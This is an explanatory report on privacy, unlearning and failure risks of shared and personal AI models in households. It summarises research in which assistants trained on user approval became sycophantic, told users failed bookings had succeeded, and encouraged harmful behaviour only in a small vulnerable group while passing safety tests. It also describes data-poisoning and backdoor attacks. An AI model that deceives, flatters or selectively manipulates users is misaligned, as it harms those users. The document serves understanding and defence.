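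DJI requires "explicit consent" for remote viewing and gives owners a passcode and controls for sharing the device. These measures are useful against outsiders, but within a family, the person who consents in the app may be the one who wants to watch, and the person being filmed may not have the app. If somebody still in the house controls the setting, Local Data Mode would stop a former partner who has moved out from watching live over the internet, but it would not protect against a partner who still lives there.

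A device could protect people better by treating each person in a home as a separate user. Each adult could have a private store that only their own phone can unlock, alongside a shared one for lamp names and the shopping list. The person who set up the device then couldn't open everyone's records. A camera could also make an obvious sound whenever anyone starts watching through it, with no setting to silence it. Separate stores would be less convenient, since people could no longer check each other's calendars, and someone who forgot their passcode might be locked out of their own notes. They also work less well for video than for memories, because a robot that films the living room records everyone in it, and the footage doesn't belong to any one person.

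## What training leaves in the weights and how it is deleted

Separate stores and access checks can stop Ben from reading Ana's notes while the notes are stored as records. If a company also trains a shared model on the notes, some of their content may end up in weights that serve every customer. A server can check whether Ben may open Ana's note, but it cannot run the same check on a sentence the model writes, because the weights contain no record of whose data shaped them.

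### Memorised examples

Memorisation occurs when a model's weights store specific training examples, which someone may then recover. Training adjusts the weights to make each example more predictable. A model can predict much of an ordinary sentence from the general rules of English, but a phone number follows no such rules, so it becomes predictable only if the weights store it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2021 that this was a practical risk by recovering hundreds of passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, some of which contained people's names and contact details. Ponomareva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that powerful modern models still memorise details of their training data and repeat them.

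Larger models tend to memorise more, and so do models trained on the same text many times. A memorisation rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another. Repetition matters in a home because a family may give an assistant its address hundreds of times but mention a diagnosis only once. A company can reduce the risk by removing repeated text and obvious identifiers before training, though a private story without repetition or obvious identifiers is harder to spot.

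### Tests of whether a record was used

A membership test is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The person running it must already have the record or guess its contents, so the test reveals less than recovering the text from the model would. It can still do harm. If a company trained a model only on messages from a fertility clinic's patients, proving that Ana's message was among them would show that she was a patient.

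Shokri and colleagues introduced these tests in 2017. Models usually predict their training examples better than similar examples that were not used in training, and the tests rely on that difference. The difference grows when a model overfits, meaning it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of patterns that apply more widely.

Researchers often measure a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that some impressive results against large pre-trained models came from a flawed comparison, in which the training records were older than the others and a program could separate them by date without using the model. In fair comparisons, the same tests did little better than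 guessing.

Adapters are more exposed. Ran and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for three language models on 8,000 to 10,000 records per task, then tested them in 15 ways. The table shows the best results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 after three passes through the data.

| Training data | AUC using the adapted model alone | AUC using the base model as well |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
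| Conversations with chatbots | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

Because some text is easy for any model to predict, it helps to compare the adapted model with the base model, which shows how much the adapter changed the prediction. On a phone, an attacker who had obtained the adapter could easily make this comparison, because every owner of the same phone has the same base model.

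More training makes the leak worse. After ten passes, the best AUC was close to 1, but by then the models had become worse at predicting new text. Ran and colleagues therefore consider three passes reasonably representative of normal use.

An AUC of 0.775 still leaves a lot of doubt about any single record. If the scores of training records and other records follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the other records will catch about 10% of the training records. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 messages, 100 of which were in the training data. The test flags about 10 of those 100 and about 99 of the other 9,900, so roughly nine flags in ten are wrong.

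An attacker can test for a person much more easily than for a single message. With the same bell curves, averaging the scores of 20 of Ana's messages gives an AUC above 0.99 if the scores vary independently. One person's messages resemble one another, so the real improvement would be smaller. But a personal adapter learns from a single person, so an attacker can combine evidence from everything that person is known to have written.

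### How the design of an adapter affects the leak

An adapter can modify different parts of a language model, and the choice makes a large difference. On the news articles, Ran and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.765 when the adapter modified all the main types of layer, but only 0.597 when it modified just the attention layers' query, key and value matrices. Modifying only one type of matrix outside the attention layers gave 0.585, and the model predicted new text almost as well as before.

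Geyko and colleagues trained adapters on an iPhone that modify only query and value matrices, using three passes through the owner's history, which resembles the safer arrangement. Heirloom, the system for carrying personalisation over to a new base model, uses adapters that modify all these types of matrix, and it tries up to 16 passes when choosing how long to train a replacement.

Ran and colleagues also tested three standard defences: dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and differential privacy. Only dropout reduced the risk while keeping the model useful. Switching off 95% of the adapter lowered the AUC on news articles by 0.154 and had little effect on the model's quality.

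None of these adapters was trained on one person's history. The film-tagging histories on the iPhone typically had 36 records, and a model can overfit 36 records much more easily than 10,000. Personal adapters may therefore leak more than these figures suggest, even with a safer choice of layers.

### Reconstructing data from weight changes

Federated learning creates a third kind of leak, during training. The weight changes that phones send come from gradients, which are lists showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct an input from its gradient by searching for one that would have produced it. Their early demonstrations used small, simple image models.

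*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists later extensions of the attacks to large batches of examples, leaks that build up over many rounds, and language models. But many of the attacks depend on conditions that a real product would not meet. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they work on modern image models when the server follows the rules but tries to learn what it can.

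To help the attacker, the researchers gave it the correct label for each picture and, in some tests, a gradient from one picture instead of a large batch. Reconstructing the pictures still looked improbable for modern, performance-optimised models. All three object detectors they tested resisted it in normal training. One became vulnerable, but only when devices trained it in a mode meant for finished models.

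This is reassuring for pictures when the server is honest, but it leaves out some stronger attacks. An attacker who already has a good model of what the private pictures look like can do much better, as can a malicious server that alters the shared model to make it leak. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) treats such servers as a separate class of attacker, and Valadi and colleagues note that devices can detect some of these alterations. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so the company has an interest in the findings.

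Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to other kinds of data, such as the typed text keyboards learn from. A keyboard maker should therefore not rely on reconstruction being difficult, and still needs secure aggregation and added noise.

Uncertainty about this attack affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that each provider might be able to reconstruct sensitive information from the weights the other shared, and the project ended without an extension. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the specific risks.

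### One record among billions or a few hundred

A shared model may learn from billions of records, so Ana's message usually has very little influence on it. But every customer can query the model, so a stranger could try millions of questions without breaking into anything. Her personal adapter learns only from her records and reveals much more about her, but an attacker has to obtain it first, for example from an unlocked phone, a backup or a company's server.

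The near-random results for pre-trained models may understate how exposed customers' data is, because companies can also add conversations during fine-tuning, when the dataset is much smaller and training may repeat each example several times. Those conditions are closer to the ones Ran and colleagues tested. But they assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and could see the exact probability of every word, and commercial chat services do not normally reveal enough for such tests. A shared model that runs on phones is easier to test this way, because a determined phone owner can copy it and examine it for as long as they like.

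Storing personal adapters in the cloud combines two of these weaknesses. Each adapter holds a lot of information about one person, and a single break-in could expose a million adapters.

### Erasing a personal instance

Deleting everything a device has learned about Ana is simple in principle, because her adapter and memory are files. The device has to erase every copy, including backups and versions synchronised with her other devices, and anything it derived from those files. Chen and colleagues' Heirloom uses an old personal model to train its successor, so deleting the old adapter after an upgrade leaves its knowledge in the new one.

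Deleting one fact is harder. If Ana wants the assistant to forget a former partner, the device can remove the stored notes that mention him, but the adapter has no separate entry for him. The reliable method is to discard the adapter and train a new one on the remaining records. In the iPhone experiments, training an adapter took from minutes to hours, depending on how long the history was.

A device can retrain its adapter without some of the owner's records only if it has kept the others. A phone that deletes its owner's history after training stores less private information, but to remove the influence of one part of that history, it would have to erase the whole adapter. A sensible design might let the owner choose between keeping an encrypted history for later corrections and keeping only the adapter.

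### Taking one person out of a shared model

The most certain way to remove Ana's influence from a shared model is to retrain it from scratch without her data. Google's newer keyboard system takes about three weeks to train an English model, and Google would have to repeat this after every deletion or collect requests into batches. It would also need everyone else's data again. The decryption keys for that system expire, so Google could not repeat an old training run.

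A company can instead build the model in separable parts. SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the training records among several smaller models and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. If Ana's records all went to one of 20 models, the company retrains only that model to remove them, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20.

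The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With S equal parts and k people spread randomly among them, the expected share of the system that needs retraining is

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 parts, one request affects 5% of the system, 20 requests affect 64%, and 100 affect more than 99%. A company with millions of customers could easily receive 100 requests in a day. Saving checkpoints during training helps, because each part can restart from the last checkpoint before the deleted record was used. In experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, but only 1.36 times faster on a much larger image collection.

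Splitting the data can also make a model worse, because no part of it is trained on all the examples. For a large language model, it may be more practical to train the base model without customers' data and give each group of customers a separate adapter. Deleting one person's data would then require retraining only that group's adapter.

The third approach, approximate unlearning, changes the finished weights. Developers might train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while also training it on other examples to preserve its general ability. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it is hard to verify that the information is gone, because a model that no longer outputs a fact in response to one question may still output it in response to another.

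Maini and colleagues created a test for this, TOFU, in 2024. They invented 200 authors, fine-tuned models on facts about them, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them. Because the facts existed nowhere else, they could compare each result with a model that had never been trained on them. None of the methods they tried was effective.

Compressing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget after unlearning with methods designed to protect general ability. When the researchers compressed the same models to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%. Such methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. This matters particularly for phones, which often store language models at this precision, so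 a vendor should test the compressed version that customers will use. Newer methods may do better, but they need to pass the same tests.

Deleting data from a model can itself leak information about that data. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) applies the idea of gradient reconstruction to the difference between a model before and after unlearning. Someone with both versions can compare them for clues to the deleted data. Old versions are easy to find in a fleet because some devices have not updated.

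A strict differential privacy guarantee reduces the need for deletion, because the finished model retains little of Ana's data. The guarantee for Google's newer keyboard is much looser.

### What a factory reset leaves behind

Erasing Ana's personal instance does not remove what she has already contributed to a shared model. If she resets her phone and deletes her assistant's memory, the company may still have copies of conversations she allowed it to use for training, and a model it has already trained on them stays the same. If she then gets a new phone that comes with that model, it may start with something learned from those conversations.

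In the keyboard example, the company cannot simply subtract Ana's change. Ben's and Chloe's changes to the weight for "tomorrow" cancelled out, so without Ana it would have stayed at 2.0 instead of rising to 2.2. But secure aggregation hid her change from the server, so the company does not know what to subtract. Even if it did, subtracting her change would not be enough, because the phones in the next round started from 2.2 and their changes depended on it. Removing her influence exactly would mean repeating every later round.

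A vendor could at least make the difference clear with two separate controls, one that erases the personal instance and another that withdraws the person's data from future shared training. For the second, the vendor should state whether it will also retrain existing models and, if so, by when.

### The Alexa children's case

The clearest US dispute about keeping voice data for training concerned children. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking COPPA, a children's privacy law. COPPA requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13, and to delete it if the parent asks.

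According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, it deleted the audio but kept transcripts in other databases. Amazon said it kept recordings partly to improve speech recognition, and the FTC argued the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the FTC's guidance for other businesses.

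The complaint also covered location data that Alexa app users had tried to delete. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was keeping some of this data, but did not fully correct the problem until early 2022. A company that has trouble finding every copy of a file will find it even harder to trace which models were trained on it.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and to follow a court order that requires it to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The settlement also bars Amazon from using voice and location data to create or improve products after a customer has asked Amazon to delete the data. Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law.

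The announcements describe deleting profiles and recordings but do not mention destroying models that Amazon had already trained on them. The FTC has used that stronger remedy in other cases. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. On the day it announced the Alexa case, it also announced a settlement requiring Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully.

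### Parents' consent to AI training

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the requirements under COPPA. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. A company now needs separate consent from a parent before disclosing a child's personal information to a third party for training or developing AI. The FTC does not regard such training as integral to the service, and a company cannot make a child's participation depend on that consent.

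This requirement applies only to disclosure to other companies. A company that makes smart speakers and trains its own model on a child's requests needs parental consent to collect and use the data, but not the separate consent for disclosure. If it keeps the recordings to improve its products, it must list that purpose, explain the business need and give a timeframe for deletion.

The updated rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. Its definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and facial templates, as Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) points out. The rule therefore covers both the voice profile that a kitchen speaker uses to recognise a child and the recordings that profile was made from.

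In 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle claims that it had illegally collected personal information from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. The dispute was not about AI training, but the settlement was 16 times what Amazon paid.

### When a model counts as personal data

European regulators have dealt more directly with whether privacy law applies to the weights themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator.

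Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, and that ordinary queries could reveal such data. The fact that its weights are only numbers is not enough. Regulators must decide case by case and consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Tests for memorisation can therefore help determine whether the GDPR applies to a model.

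It would be hard for a personal adapter to qualify. ODO 24's *Processing of personal data in the context of artificial intelligence models* repeats the opinion's example of a model that inherently contains information about a person because it was fine-tuned on their recordings to imitate their voice. An adapter that imitates how Ana writes emails seems very similar. If a company stores it on a server, she has a strong argument that her right to erasure covers the adapter as well as the emails.

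For a shared model, the consequences of unlawful training depend on what remains in the weights. If the model still contains personal data, regulators must examine whether the unlawful training makes its later use unlawful too. Another company that deploys the model should check how its developer obtained the data. But if the developer makes the model anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach should not affect it. This gives companies a reason to invest in preventing memorisation, but it also means a company could train a model unlawfully and keep it.

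Regulators can still punish the original breach. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* adds that regulators can order the model deleted. People can also ask a company to erase data it has processed unlawfully, although Velli (2024) notes that erasing data from a trained model may be technically complex. A regulator that ordered erasure would have to decide whether approximate unlearning was good enough.

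The rules may change again. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and make it easier for companies to justify using personal data to develop AI. The EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page lists a joint opinion on the package, dated 11 February 2026, from the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both supported simplifying the law but raised "key concerns".

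## How a shared model fails for everyone at once

Suppose a company has devices in a million homes, and each update to a model has a 1% chance of introducing a serious defect. If every home trains its own separate model, about 10,000 homes get a defect with each round of updates. If all the homes use one shared model, the expected number is also 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

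With separate models, the number of homes affected varies very little from round to round. Its standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so it will fall between 9,800 and 10,200 in 19 rounds out of 20. With a shared model and monthly updates, the chance of at least one universal failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

Real personal instances fall between these extremes, because most share a base model and run the same training program. The third row of the table shows the result if half the risk comes from the base model and half from each home's own training.

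| Design | Most updates | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | No homes (99%) | All million homes (1%) |
| Fully separate models | About 10,000 homes | Rarely far from 10,000 |
| Personal instances on a common base | About 5,000 homes (99.5%) | All million homes (0.5%) |

The averages are equal, but simultaneous failures may do more harm. A heating company that could send engineers to 10,000 homes with faulty thermostats over a few weeks could not send them to a million homes on the same cold night.

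### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a shared model involved a chatbot rather than a household device. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it was more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

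The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small added reward can have this effect when two answers are close. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 7, while users' ratings give them 2 and 6. If the ratings count with a weight of w, the totals are

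honest: 8 + 2w

flattering: 7 + 6w

The honest answer wins until w reaches 0.25. Above that, training favours flattery, although the main reward still prefers honesty.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' response and released the model. That response was poor evidence, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly in a trial as well as in training. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

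Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In later tests by Meta researchers, placing a matching user profile just before the question made 14 models about seven percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour and personality problems, even when user trials look good.

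### What happens when a company trains on approval

Meta had run a more controlled experiment on its own assistant, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The feedback was the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training, and tested them on real users.

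All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights, but helpfulness fell more at 0.3. With too much weight on hearts, the model also began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use the heart to close a friendly conversation.

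Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. A company can therefore predict approval quite accurately and still make its assistant worse by training it to maximise approval.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports the same problem with thumbs-up ratings, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation, when they are thanking the model. Users also rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give a long answer instead of asking. This would be a problem in a home assistant that needs to know which lamp its owner means. The team stopped using these ratings as a direct training reward and now uses them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

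### The minority who reward manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model might learn to do to get users' approval. Because experiments on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, a language model simulated the users and rated the conversations. An assistant with 8 billion parameters learned from these ratings over several rounds.

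In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users usually rated the assistant badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed temptations such as drugs with a therapy chatbot and approved when it encouraged them. The chatbot gave sound advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

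Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% did. The assistant learned to give it to those 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. It told them apart by clues in their background information, and still did so when that information did not describe them as gullible.

A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose users who want harmful encouragement rate the model one point higher when they receive it, and all other users rate it one point lower. If the model encourages everyone, the average rating changes by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages this behaviour. If it encourages only the 2% who want it, the average rises by 0.02 because the other users' ratings don't change. A shared model can learn to encourage only those users because, as with disordered speech, the input reveals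 what kind of user it comes from.

A failure in a shared model can therefore reach every home and still harm only some of the people in them, which makes it harder to notice. After training with 2% of such users, the assistant scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Making ordinary safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them.

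Separate personal models would not obviously be safer. Williams and colleagues expected that training a personal adapter on one user's approval would make these effects worse, though they did not test it. Their experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful advice, but they don't measure how many real users would.

### What later work found

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited those users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models exploited them more when a general assistant gave advice about risky behaviour (+0.81) and in political flattery (+0.72), so a vendor cannot assume that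 a bigger model will resist bad incentives.

Most of the safety benchmarks checked did not predict which models would turn harmful. A sycophancy test did predict this in the advice setting, where the model had to infer from the user's writing what the user wanted to hear.

The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model compare five of its own answers to the same message, so training could strengthen only what the model already said fairly often. In the 2024 experiments, the program collected 160 conversations and trained on the ten best-rated and the ten worst-rated, so a rare harmful answer could be selected for training. A company that selects thumbs-up conversations from millions of chats is probably closer to the second method.

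Two studies from autumn 2026 challenge the view that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In one of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the tendency came from earlier stages, when the models learned from ordinary text and example answers.

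In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at the ratings themselves. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three public datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
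| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest, and often largest when the user is right. But training can exaggerate a modest preference, as in the earlier example of the 60% who preferred short answers. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets. That may be enough to make an assistant agree nearly every time unless another reward counteracts it.

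These findings do not rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' models learned from fixed, published datasets, not from a stream of ratings by their own users. Their results concern the source of a model's general level of sycophancy, whereas OpenAI was explaining a sudden increase over the previous version of the same model. The results do suggest that a vendor could stop using customers' ratings and still ship a sycophantic model.

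### Poisoning through ratings

Unlike the failures described so far, poisoning is deliberate. Someone places data or feedback in a training set so that the trained model behaves as they want. If each home has its own model, corrupting one home's data affects only that home, but the same effort may affect every customer when they share a model.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could do this using only messages and ratings. The user cannot write the model's answers, but can steer it into sometimes producing a chosen falsehood and then approve those answers. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Before the training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it did so in up to 65%, with nobody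 steering it.

Diluting the bad examples helped less than one might expect. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned examples. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the problem.

The attack was much less effective on open questions, where the model had to answer in its own words. It usually gave the answer it had learned before the poisoning, and in one trial with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Computer code was the exception, and 60% of the model's solutions contained a known security weakness. The researchers used small open models and could not test whatever safeguards commercial services have. Limiting the weight of one account's ratings would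 be an obvious safeguard, though a determined attacker could open more accounts.

### Why a large training set offers little protection

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a poisoner needs roughly the same number of documents however large the training dataset is, so a larger dataset is not safer. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (in this case, producing gibberish) that appears only after a particular trigger phrase.

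Planting 100 documents did not work reliably, but planting 250 did at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

These documents stood in for web pages, which reach a model by a different route from customers' conversations. But the researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage where companies are more likely to use what customers say. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. A larger fleet therefore gives an attacker more devices through which to submit poisoned data, without requiring much more of it.

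The results cover simple behaviours and fairly small models. In another test, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, but the researchers did not establish whether one would survive all the later training that a commercial model receives. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the bad examples first. The developer can then filter out suspicious examples before training and search the finished model for triggers.

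### Bad contributors the server cannot see

That advantage depends on being able to inspect the data. Secure aggregation removes much of the advantage because it hides each phone's contribution inside a total. In the keyboard example, Ana, Ben and Chloe's phones sent changes of +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3 to the weight for "tomorrow". If Ben tampers with his phone so that it sends +3.0 instead, the server receives a total of 3.9 and raises the weight by the average, 1.3. It cannot distinguish one large change from three changes of 1.3. If the total looked absurd, the server could discard the whole round, but it still couldn't identify which phone to exclude next time.

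A server that could see the separate changes could do better, for example by using their median. The median of +0.6, +3.0 and +0.3 is +0.6, so Ben's exaggeration would have no more effect than any other value above +0.6. However, a rule that ignores unusual contributions also ignores honest people who are unusual, such as those whose speech the shared model already handles badly.

Differential privacy already limits the size of each change, which helps without singling anyone out. With a limit of 0.5 and 6,500 phones in a round, one phone can move the average by less than 0.0001. But if the phones apply the limit themselves, a tampered phone can skip it. Cryptographic proofs can let a phone show that its change is within the limit without revealing the change, though this takes extra computing. Alternatively, a program inside protected hardware can check each change and reject bad ones without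 the company's staff seeing any of them.

The added noise also limits what a poisoner can do, but this protection weakens quickly as the poisoner controls more phones, so one who controls hundreds is the more serious threat.

### Testing before release

The case for a central operator is that it can do things no single household can. A company can test one update for a million homes far more thoroughly than a phone can test its owner's adapter overnight, so a shared update may be less likely to be defective than a private one. The opening example used the same 1% chance of a defect for both.

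For example, since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has adopted a method of testing unreleased models on real past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how software removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message, and has the new model write the next answer. Other models then check the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used to improve models.

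Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 manipulation study, also co-wrote the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It examined kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half. For banned content, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

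Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The worst error was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

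Replaying real conversations should work well for the problem of the 2%, because the sample includes vulnerable users in roughly their true proportion. It might also have caught the flattery in GPT-4o if someone had thought to look for it. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. At that rate, a service with a billion messages a day would still have 5,000 faults daily. Replay would also miss a backdoor unless someone in the sample happened to use the trigger.

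The method also requires the company to hold conversations that its software can read. An operator that has given up that access for privacy could replay public conversations instead. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 public conversations, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

### Staged release and rollback

A company can also limit the damage from defects that its tests miss by sending an update to a few homes first. Suppose it starts with 10,000 of the million homes, and that this stage reveals nine defects in ten. The expected number of homes affected by each update is then

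0.01 × (0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000) = 1,090

This is about a ninth of the original 10,000, and the chance of a universal failure falls from 1% to 0.1%. Staging doesn't help fully separate models, because a successful update in one home is little evidence that a different update will work in another.

The first stage works because some patterns are visible only across many homes. If 2% of households normally complain in a given week, 10,000 homes produce about 200 complaints, give or take 14. A defect that raises the rate to 3% produces about 300, which is far outside the normal range. A family with a defective device sees only a single malfunction, which could happen with any device.

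A staged rollout fails when the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group liked it. A short trial would also miss a heating fault that appears only in winter, or harm that builds up over months.

The operator also has an advantage in repairing the model. Five days after the GPT-4o update began, hundreds of millions of people had the old model back without doing anything. ChatGPT runs in data centres, so OpenAI only had to change which model its servers loaded. A home robot that runs its model on board has to be switched on and connected to receive a correction, and it should store the last good version in case the faulty one stops it from connecting.

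Restoring the old weights does not undo everything that happened in the meantime. An assistant may have saved false memories about its users, and a robot may have broken things. The devices also recorded interactions with the faulty model, including high ratings for flattering answers. The company needs to keep those records out of the next round of training, or the next version may learn the same fault.

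## How a personal instance goes wrong in one home

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people because every copy ran on servers it controlled. If the assistant on Ben's phone goes wrong, the vendor may never find out, and Ben may not notice either. The fault could come from how its adapter was trained, from what it remembers about him, or from a false memory that somebody else planted.

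### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

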